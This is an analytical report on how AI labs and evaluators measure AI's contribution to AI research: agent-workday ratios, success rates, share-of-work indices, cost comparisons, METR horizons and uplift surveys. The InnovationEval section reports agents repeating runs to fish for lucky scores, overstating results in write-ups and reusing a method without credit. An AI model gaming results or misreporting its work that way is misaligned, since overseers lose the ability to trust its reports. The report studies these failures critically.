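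An error rate that changed over time would be worse. Newer agents may write more convincing accounts of work that failed. If the classifier wrongly counted more of these as successes in October than in March, part of the rise would not be real. The September report gives no error rate for the classifier, though OpenAI conceded that success measures are "complex to develop and validate".

The human-time estimates have their own problems. OpenAI presumably had a model make them, since nobody could time people on thousands of tasks that agents had already done. Epoch AI does this in a study of OpenAI's public Codex repository, asking three frontier models how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI tools, would need to reproduce each accepted code change. But reproducing a fix is often much quicker than finding it. A researcher might spend two days tracking down a fault that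 takes one line to repair, and a model given only that line could easily estimate ten minutes.

If the model estimates a task's length from the whole session, the agent's performance may influence the estimate. A task looks easy if the agent finished it quickly and hard if the agent struggled for hours. More successes would then end up in the short bands and more failures in the long ones, making agents look worse at long tasks than they are.

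Dropping the uncertain cases could matter most. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can't determine the outcome of 40. A success rate of 46% among the other 60 means about 28 known successes, so the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. OpenAI's September report does not give the share of tasks dropped.

The dropped tasks are probably not typical either. Running a script shows right away whether an agent has repaired it, but if the agent explains why a training run behaved strangely, nobody may know for weeks whether the explanation was right. The published rates therefore probably describe engineering better than they describe research.

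### The rise from March to October

Agents' total success rate was higher than their unassisted rate of 46%, because they completed some of the other tasks with help. In September, OpenAI found that over half of successful tasks of four to eight human hours involved at least one intervention, so the number of assisted successes could be large. If half of the successes in that band still needed help in October, when 35% of the band's tasks succeeded unassisted, the total success rate for the band would be 70%. If only a third needed help, it would be about 53%.

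OpenAI counted interventions but did not report how long they took. Reminding an agent where the data is stored and spending an hour rewriting its plan are both interventions, but in the first case the agent has still done nearly all the work.

The September figures run from January to July. The November figures compare March with October, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI used an updated methodology for them. The two sets therefore do not form one series, and joining them could make a change in the method look like a change in the agents.

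OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. Sorting tasks by length only partly controls for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. From 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI put the unassisted success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and agents never improved, an increase in monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to two fifths would still raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%.

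Researchers have probably become somewhat better at delegating, since people learn what agents are good at and OpenAI saw monitoring grow considerably between January and August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were handing over more high-level work, and researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, in which case the rise would understate how much agents improved. The doubling in the shorter band and near-tripling in the longer one seem too large to come mainly from better delegation, although the published figures aren't enough to separate its effect from that of better agents.

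### Which kinds of research work agents complete

AI research includes tasks as different as monitoring a run and writing serving code, and an average over them doesn't describe either one. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using Epoch AI's taxonomy of research tasks, which is meant to solve this problem. The researchers at Epoch AI tried to split a task if two parts of it seemed likely to become automated at very different times.

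They then rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything. At 3, it does large pieces of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising and approving the result. This level is close to the threshold Anthropic uses in its index of AI's share of research work. At 5, AI completes the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

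Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective. It also warned that a list based on how people do research could miss progress that AI systems make in other ways. For instance, agents might never need to write the summary memos that human researchers write for each other.

Unlike these ratings, OpenAI's token counts don't measure how much of a task agents handle. High-level planning needs few words, so its minimal share of tokens is weak evidence that people still set the priorities. An agent could write one paragraph recommending that a month-long project be abandoned and then generate thousands of lines of code for its replacement, and nearly all of those tokens would count as building.

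The interviews in OpenAI's November report are more informative about judgment. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", a common term for careless, low-quality AI output. Such failures can easily go uncounted in a success rate. Code can pass its tests and still be so bloated that the next person struggles to change it, and an analysis can answer the question but overlook an odd result that mattered.

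The same interviewees credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last. These are a few employees' impressions, but they suggest that the division of labor in OpenAI's August data may already be out of date.

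### Human-equivalent yield

To convert agent-workdays into human workdays, it helps to define a human-equivalent yield: the human working days saved by one agent-workday, after deducting failures and the time people spend on review. If all the runs are alike, the yield is

Y = (p × h − r) ÷ d

Here p is the success rate, h is the estimated human time per task, r is the review time per run and d is the agent runtime per run, with all times in hours. A successful run saves h hours and a failed one saves nothing, so the average saving before review is p × h. Review takes r hours either way, so the net saving is p × h − r. Dividing that by d gives human hours saved per agent-hour, which equals human workdays saved per agent-workday.

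All the numbers in this example are invented except the success rate. An agent-workday consists of four two-hour runs, each on a task that would take a person three hours. Agents succeed 46% of the time, and a person spends half an hour reviewing each run. The four runs save 5.52 hours of human work on average, and reviewing them takes 2 hours, so the net saving is 3.52 hours. Dividing that by eight hours gives a yield of 0.44.

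If the agent needs only half an hour per run, sixteen runs fit into the agent-workday, and the yield is 1.76. The tasks, success rate and review time are the same in both cases. An agent-workday ratio of 3.1 would correspond to 1.4 human workdays saved per human workday with the slower agent and 5.5 with the faster one, so a reader cannot tell from the ratio alone which figure, if either, is true of OpenAI.

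The yield is also very sensitive to the other inputs, as the table shows. Every row changes the example with two-hour runs.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (0.46 × 3 − 0.5) ÷ 2 | 0.44 |
| Success rate of 23%, as in March | (0.23 × 3 − 0.5) ÷ 2 | 0.10 |
| Review takes an hour and a half | (0.46 × 3 − 1.5) ÷ 2 | −0.06 |
| Six-hour tasks, 35% success, one hour of review | (0.35 × 6 − 1) ÷ 2 | 0.55 |

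At the March success rate, review takes up most of the time the agent saves. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the yield, because review time stays the same. If this roughly describes OpenAI, the rise in success rate between March and October may have mattered more than the rise in runtime. The negative yield in the third row means that researchers would have got more done without the agent.

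Review also limits how many such runs a person can handle. At a ratio of 3.1, each researcher would have 12.4 two-hour runs to review a day, which would take 6.2 hours at half an hour each. Half-hour runs would need 24.8 hours of review a day, so the faster agent could not save 5.5 workdays unless review became much quicker. At the October average of 5.7, two-hour runs would need 11.4 hours. OpenAI's researchers must be running longer sessions, reviewing faster than this or leaving a lot of output unread. Subagents probably account for much of the reduction in review time, since the agent that started them can check their work and pass on only a summary.

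Quick review can also miss errors. OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A flaw like this in mathematics is at least visible on the page. In AI research, a mistaken result might lead a team to spend weeks on experiments that could not work, and the formula above does not count that lost time.

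A high success rate does not guarantee a high yield. Take an agent that watches a training run for ten hours. A person might have looked in a few times, for an hour in total. With the 79% success rate that OpenAI found for monitoring and six minutes of review, the yield is (0.79 × 1 − 0.1) ÷ 10, or about 0.07. The agent does the job well, but the hours it adds to the ratio replace very little human labor. (The estimate changes completely if a person would otherwise have stayed up all night with the run.)

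The formula also leaves out some benefits. A failed attempt can produce usable code or rule out a wrong explanation, and a run that fails unassisted may need only a short correction to succeed. But agents also complete some tasks that nobody would have spent three hours on. If a researcher has an agent test twenty variants out of curiosity, where a person would have tested two, the human-time estimate counts all twenty. The extra eighteen are worth something, but probably much less than the time a person would have needed to test them.

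### METR's time horizons

Outside OpenAI, the best-known measure of how much work an agent can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, they timed people with relevant expertise and had models attempt the same tasks. Like OpenAI's bands, the horizon measures the size of the task, so a model with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily run for five hours.

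In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

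OpenAI's success rates allow a rough comparison. The October rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, and the March rates imply one of about 50 minutes. These estimates assume that a typical task is at the logarithmic midpoint of its band, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and that success declines with task length along the S-shaped curve METR uses. Each estimate uses only two data points, and the March estimate is well outside the bands OpenAI reported.

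On this estimate, the horizon for unassisted work at OpenAI doubled about every five months, which is close to the pace METR measured. Cotra puts the long-run doubling time from 2019 through 2025 at a little over six months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The similar pace is some evidence that better models explain most of the rise in OpenAI's success rates, since METR's results don't depend on what OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate.

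A rival company's model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours on benchmark tasks when OpenAI's agents managed about 50 minutes on real research tasks. The difference between the companies' models is unlikely to explain such a gap. A benchmark task has to contain everything needed to attempt it, whereas a request from a colleague often leaves out much of the context. Epoch AI makes a similar objection to METR's tasks, arguing that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. OpenAI's rate also counts any task that needed help as a failure, even if the help took a minute.

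So it would be a mistake to estimate the yield of an agent-workday at OpenAI from a benchmark horizon. The horizons have also become less precise as they have grown. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks were more often guessed than measured, and that the model had already solved nearly everything in the set. A test can't measure a model's ability precisely when the model solves almost all of it.

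Human time is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports OpenAI's choice of bands, because tasks of four to eight hours should be harder for agents than tasks of two to four hours. Dividing tasks shorter than half an hour into bands would show very little about their difficulty.

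A second reanalysis tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats the average time of people who succeeded at a task as exact, even if only one or two did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

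An error of that size would seriously affect OpenAI's figures, because each band spans only a factor of two. A task that really takes three hours could be counted as taking 6.9 hours, in the next band, or 1.3 hours, below both bands. If the error stayed the same from March to October, success would still have risen, but on tasks of a different length from the ones OpenAI names. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single success rate, including the 46%.

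METR revised its tests in November. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

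In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored and did not consider useful in any case. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't check the answers to either task, which also makes such abilities hard to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, which is possible for code and mathematics but not for choosing a new research direction.

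These results fit the complaints about judgment in OpenAI's interviews and show why the measurements are getting harder. Testing an agent on a week-long task requires paying experts, often several, to spend a week on it, and if the task is open-ended, someone then has to decide whether the result was any good. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own researchers' tasks, even with the classifier.

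### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested agents on a complete research project in October 2026. In the evaluation, InnovationEval, an agent has to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

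Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when methods were compared after similar amounts of training time and improvements that broke the task's rules were excluded. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier techniques that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

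Both agents nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which would sometimes produce a higher score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but they had to check every result by hand.

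The human-equivalent yield of these projects would be negative, because the runs saved nobody any work and then took up researchers' time. A classifier that relied on the write-ups could even have counted them as successes. OpenAI's classifier may well examine the evidence more closely, but its accuracy matters most in cases like these, where an agent has worked for a long time and produced little useful work.

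Knowing the method did not fully solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing its write-up, had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

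InnovationEval is much harder than the work OpenAI's researchers usually delegate. It allows no human direction, and it has so far used only one published technique, so the agents might have done better with another. Owen and Bye consider recent progress exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. The InnovationEval result is compatible with a 46% success rate on well-defined tasks of a few hours. A researcher who breaks a project into such tasks and discards the failures can get a good deal of work out of agents that would fail to run the whole project alone.

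## Counting AI's contribution by share of work, cost and headcount

Calculating the human-equivalent yield for a whole laboratory requires knowing how long people spend reviewing agents' work, which is hard to record. Several measures avoid this problem by ignoring running time. Anthropic estimates how much of its research its Claude models lead. OpenAI compares spending on agents with spending on people, and has also asked people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for agents. METR compares what agents and people achieve with the same budget.

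### Anthropic's share-of-work index

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic published this index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how agents are overseen and how computing power is allocated.

Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work under human supervision, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works out why a data pipeline has broken, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer makes that decision and may spend some time checking the fix. Anthropic found no work at level 5, which is full automation.

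More than 90% of the work was at the level of "AI collaboration" or above, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. "AI collaboration" probably corresponds to Epoch AI's level 3, at which AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. If so, about 64% of the work was one level below the threshold.

A threshold can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose leading a task means doing at least 75% of it, and Claude did 70% of every task in February and 80% in August. The index would jump from 0 to 100%, although Claude's share of the work had grown by only ten percentage points. The actual rise to 26% could also come from a moderate improvement on tasks that were already close to level 4. With so much work at level 3, another moderate improvement could raise the index just as steeply.

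To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. The 378 most specific categories each cover about 40 of the sampled tasks on average, so a single rating can hide a lot of variation. For example, Claude might handle 35 routine data repairs alone but need close direction for the five that matter most.

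The index also needs weights, because otherwise renaming a file would count as much as debugging a training run. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. This could mean the time people now spend on a task or the time they would need without Claude, and the two can give very different results.

Suppose a laboratory does three kinds of work, each of which used to take people 100 hours a month. Claude now leads one of them, and people spend ten hours a month supervising it. Weighted by the time people now spend, Claude leads 10 of 210 hours, or about 5% of the work. Weighted by the time people would need without Claude, it leads 100 of 300 hours, or 33%. The first method gives work very little weight in the index once Claude takes it over. The second avoids this but requires an estimate of how long the work would take without Claude, which gets harder to make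 as fewer people do the work themselves.

Agents also change what work a laboratory does. If Claude makes small experiments so easy that researchers run ten times as many, the extra experiments count as research work that Claude leads, and Claude's share rises even if people do the same work as before. The extra experiments may be useful, but a rising share doesn't mean that Claude has replaced any human labor.

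### Ratings supplied by Claude

Claude supplied many of the ratings. According to IT之家, Claude investigated how Anthropic carries out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level of automation. This makes it practical to rate hundreds of categories repeatedly, which would take researchers a lot of time to do themselves. But two Claude models may well make the same mistakes, so the second is a weaker check than a person would be.

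The evidence may also be biased. Claude writes much of the record of the tasks it works on, and agents do not always describe their work accurately. In Epoch AI's test of agents on a complete research project, Claude Fable 5 reported better results than it had achieved. A grader that relied on such an account could conclude that Claude had led a task when an engineer had rescued it.

Even a modest error rate would matter because so much work is at level 3. Suppose the grader mistakes 10% of that work for level 4 and makes no errors in the other direction. If the reported share were 26%, the true share would be about 19%.

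The reported share for February was under 1%, which is some reassurance about the grader. If half of Anthropic's work was at level 3 that month, the grader wrongly promoted at most 2% of it. But this is only evidence about the grader and records used for February. If Anthropic rated August with a newer, more generous Claude model, part of the increase would come from the change of grader. Anthropic could test this by having one model rate both months and having engineers rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

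Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company. That should help, although outsiders may still be unable to check the evaluators' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The index can be converted very roughly into a ratio of AI work to human work. If Claude did all of the work it led and none of the rest, the ratio would be 26 to 74, or 0.35. If it also did half of the work at level 3, its share would be 58% and the ratio about 1.4. Both ratios are well below OpenAI's 3.1 for the same month. This doesn't show that OpenAI was further ahead, because Claude's share in Anthropic's index doesn't rise when it takes ten hours over a task instead of one.

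### Agent spending and labor costs

OpenAI compared internal agent usage with human labor costs in its November report. At its simplest, such a comparison divides the dollar value of the agents' usage by the cost of employing the researchers over the same period. Both amounts are in dollars, so the calculation doesn't require deciding how many hours make an agent's workday. Waiting time also affects the result less, because an agent that spends the night waiting for a training job generates few tokens and so costs little.

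OpenAI's usage figures for October give a rough estimate of $3,260 per researcher per day at API list prices (0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400), or about $750,000 over a year of 230 working days. The same calculation gave a minimum average of $940 per researcher per day for August.

So if the average member of the research organization cost OpenAI less than $750,000 a year, including shares and benefits, its agents' usage in October was worth more at list prices than its researchers' labor that month. At an average of $1.5 million, agent usage would have been worth at least half as much as the labor. These are minimum figures, and the true ratio could be much higher.

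The result also depends heavily on the month, because salaries change slowly compared with agent usage. At the monthly doubling that Emberson estimated, agent usage would go from half of labor costs to twice labor costs in two months.

Dividing the same minimum averages by the agent-workday ratios gives a cost per agent-workday, at list prices, of at least $300 in August and $570 in October. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,350 per working day, so the October minimum is about 13% of the cost of that researcher's day. A ratio based on spending can therefore be far below one based on running time. In October, agents ran for 5.7 times as long as people worked, but with researchers at $1 million a year, the minimum for agent spending was 0.75 times labor costs.

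List prices can be very different from what the agents cost OpenAI. Besides paying for the processors and electricity a request uses, the seller wants to recover the cost of training the model and make a profit. If running a model cost OpenAI 30% of the list price, the median researcher's $2,400 of usage would cost $720.

An agent's list price stays the same, but its real cost to OpenAI varies with the time of day and how scarce computing power is. If OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, a dollar of internal usage at list prices costs it up to a dollar in lost revenue. If the processors would otherwise have stood idle overnight, the additional cost is little more than the electricity.

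List prices also change for commercial reasons. If OpenAI halved its prices to compete with a rival, measured spending on agents would halve even if they did the same work. Researchers may also use unreleased models, which have no public price, so someone has to assume one. Labor costs have a similar problem. If part of researchers' pay is in shares, a rise in the company's valuation could make them more expensive and lower the ratio without any change in how they work.

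None of these costs measures the value of the work. Ten dollars of usage could save millions by catching a fault before a large training run, while $10,000 of usage could produce code that nobody keeps. Outside customers who pay the list price presumably expect at least that much value in return. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their usage and have no limit on it, so the same can't be assumed of them.

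*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a related metric, the capital share of spending on AI research and development. As AI takes over work from people, one would expect more of the budget to go to computing power and less to salaries.

The capital share has the advantage of including experiments, which the comparison of agents with salaries leaves out. But it can't distinguish spending on agents from spending on experiments. Suppose a team spends $4 million on people, $5 million on experiments and $1 million on agents, for a capital share of 60%. Spending another $3 million on agents would raise the share to 69%. Spending it on larger experiments instead would raise the share by the same amount, although AI would have taken over no more of the team's work. The paper proposes using the capital share with other metrics, including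 how researchers divide their time, which would help to tell these cases apart.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for results as well as costs. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve equal improvements. A laboratory gets more from the agent below that budget and more from people above it.

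This assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do, which METR considers a good description of agents so far. An agent may quickly find the easy improvements and then make almost no progress, however long it runs. METR compares this to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches and so doesn't double the harvest by returning to the same tree.

The agent-workday ratio does not reflect this effect, because an agent's tenth day on a problem adds as much to the total as its first. METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, also does not fully specify how much an agent may spend. This omission matters more as agents keep making progress over long, expensive runs.

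METR tried the new measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The contest is far smaller in scale than training a leading model, but it has produced at least one technique that developers now use widely, the Muon optimizer. Its results are fairly quick to check, since the fastest training runs take less than two minutes.

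For the human side of the comparison, METR interviewed two frequent contributors. Their answers implied that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at $150 an hour, or $2,400, rounded to $2,500. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind recent contributions and got a roughly similar result, but it considered all these estimates very uncertain.

METR then ran agents on a version of the program from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%, or roughly one second of training time. METR concluded that agents working alone would not dramatically speed up progress on NanoGPT, though they might still help people a great deal.

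Some of the agents' apparent progress was noise. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to improve even if none of the changes work. When METR retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the programs were no faster than the starting version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best-performing models' changes.

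Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because METR gave the agents continuous access to four machines with powerful processors. If the same split applied to a $3,000 budget, $300 to $900 would pay for the agent's inference. The median OpenAI researcher used more than that in one day in October. Most of that usage was not necessarily wasted, because OpenAI's researchers can move their agents to a new problem when progress slows and suggest ideas that an agent would not find alone.

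The horizon in dollars depends strongly on what people are paid. At $600 an hour, which may be closer to the cost of a researcher at a leading laboratory, a 1% improvement would cost $9,600. The agent with a $3,000 horizon would then have a horizon of at least $11,500, even though it was no better. The improvement at which people overtake the agent changes less, particularly if the agent has nearly stopped making progress. METR also expects the ranking of models to stay the same despite such errors, so the horizon is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a model is worth.

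A $3,000 horizon means that the agent and people would achieve equal progress on that budget, so it is not the amount saved. A laboratory should switch to people earlier, once another dollar spent on the agent brings less progress than another dollar spent on people. Suppose the agent's first $500 improves the program by 0.8%, which would cost $2,000 in human labor, and its next $2,500 adds only 0.4%, which people could achieve for $1,000. The laboratory should stop the agent after $500 and pay people $1,000 for the remaining 0.4%, which would save $1,500, or half the horizon.

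NanoGPT suits the method unusually well because training time is a clear target and progress on it has been steady, whereas much of AI research has no single number to improve. METR couldn't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest, which would exaggerate how well the models would do on new problems. The models tested are no longer the latest, so today's horizons are probably longer. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the horizon, as METR defines it, will no longer exist.

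### Trading headcount for agents

OpenAI's November report also includes a survey in which 101 people said what share of their team they would give up in exchange for three months' use of frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI.

To convert this into a ratio, suppose the median respondent has a team of ten. Giving up 40% leaves six people with agents, whom the respondent considers about as productive as ten without agents. The agents therefore contribute the equivalent of four human workdays for every six that the remaining people work, a ratio of 0.67.

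In general, if a respondent would trade a share s of the team, the ratio of AI to human contribution is

C = s ÷ (1 − s)

With s = 0.4, C is 0.67. If output is proportional to the number of people, the same answer implies that agents multiply each person's output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

This is far below the agent-workday ratios of 3.1 in August and 5.7 in October. The median respondent would have to be willing to give up 76% of the team for agents to contribute 3.1 human workdays per workday of the remaining people, and 85% for agents to contribute 5.7.

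If 5.7 agent-workdays contribute 0.67 human workdays, each agent-workday is equivalent to about 0.12 human workdays. With the August ratio, the figure would be 0.22. Both values seem plausible for a mixture of useful coding, failed attempts and long hours of monitoring. The survey ratio is much lower than the runtime ratio, which makes sense because respondents who have had to check and repair agents' work probably take that time into account.

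The calculation assumes, among other things, that 40% is the most the median respondent would give up. The true limit could be higher if the survey offered a list of percentages, or if people stopped at a round number. The calculation also assumes that the alternative is a team with no agents. If respondents imagined keeping older agents, their answers would measure only the advantage of the newest ones, and the total contribution of AI would be larger.

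C also depends on who leaves, and a manager would probably not choose the 40% at random. If the people who left had contributed only 25% of the team's output, the agents would have to replace just that quarter, and C would fall to 0.33. Losing people can also help those who stay, even without agents, because they may get more computing power for their own experiments and spend less time in meetings. A respondent who took this into account would accept a larger cut, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

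The three-month period makes the answer harder to interpret. A team can postpone training new colleagues or tidying its code for three months, but not indefinitely, so a permanent trade might be much less attractive. If respondents instead imagined losing people permanently in return for only three months of agents, their answers would imply that agents are worth far more than 0.67.

Finally, nobody in the survey had to go through with the trade. Some people may have named a low figure because they disliked the idea of replacing colleagues, and others may have overestimated tools they enjoy using or help to build. Their answers are informed opinions about the value of agents, with much the same weaknesses as people's reports of their own speed-up.

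The survey and the spending figures together give a rough test of whether the agents are worth their price. In October, the average researcher used at least $3,260 of inference a day at list prices. If that replaced 0.67 of a human workday, replacing a full workday cost at least $4,890, or about $1.1 million a year. At list prices, agents would be cheaper than additional researchers only if each researcher cost more than that. If OpenAI's own cost were 30% of list prices, the threshold would fall to about $340,000. Both thresholds are rough, and the conclusion depends heavily on the price of inference.

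### How the measures compare

The table sets out what each measure counts and what could raise it without a matching increase in useful work by AI.

| Measure | What it counts | Unit | What would inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workday ratio (OpenAI) | Running time of agents relative to human working time | Agent-workdays per human workday | Slow models, waiting, retries and subagents that repeat each other's work |
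| Share of work led by AI (Anthropic) | Kinds of task on which AI does most of the work under supervision | Percentage of research work, weighted by human working time | Generous ratings by Claude, or many extra tasks that people would not have done |
| Agent spending relative to labor costs (OpenAI) | Value of inference relative to the cost of staff | Dollars per dollar of labor cost | List prices far above internal cost, a switch to more expensive models, or wasted tokens |
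| Capital share of research spending | Spending on computing power and other capital | Percentage of the research budget | Larger experiments, or higher prices for processors |
| Expenditure horizon (METR) | Budget at which people begin to achieve more than an agent | Dollars, for one problem | High assumed pay, lucky runs, or a model trained on the same problem |
| Headcount trade (OpenAI) | Staff that people say they would give up for agents | Percentage of a team | Enthusiasm for the tools, or departures that would have cost the team little anyway |

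## What surveys and trials show about individual speed-up

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a person's speed or output compared with working without them. Someone who finishes two days' work in one day with AI has an uplift of 2. Researchers have to estimate uplift because the same person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. They either ask people, as OpenAI did in its headcount survey, or randomly assign who may use AI.

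A count of agent runtime doesn't compare researchers' output with and without agents, so an agent-workday ratio of 3.1 is compatible with an uplift of 3, of 1.1 or even below 1. Comparing output before and after researchers adopted agents doesn't isolate the effect of agents either, because the available computing power also grew, as OpenAI pointed out about its own data.

### Speed and value

Uplift also has more than one meaning, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a code change takes, so the engineer writes four documents and eight code changes in the same day.

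With AI, the engineer's old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The increase in value is between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

These differences are small, but they grow quickly when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

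| Time for a code change | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Falls from 5 hours to 1 hour | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |

This order holds if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the human effort behind OpenAI's Codex code overstate the time saved for a similar reason. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

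### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts, and paid about 70% of them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may well over-represent people with unusual views on AI.

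METR asked about speed and value separately. It asked people how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was a factor of 3. It asked about value in three ways, including how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, well below the figure for speed, as METR had expected.

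METR asked respondents the same question about three dates. The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess, so the series mainly shows what respondents believed about the trend in spring 2026.

Respondents seem to have found the questions hard. METR worded two of the value questions so that their answers should roughly agree, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could view public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

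METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Their estimates may have been more realistic because they knew of METR's earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

### Surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly surveyed its employees about their productivity. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported an average gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier (Anthropic 2025, published that December). They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

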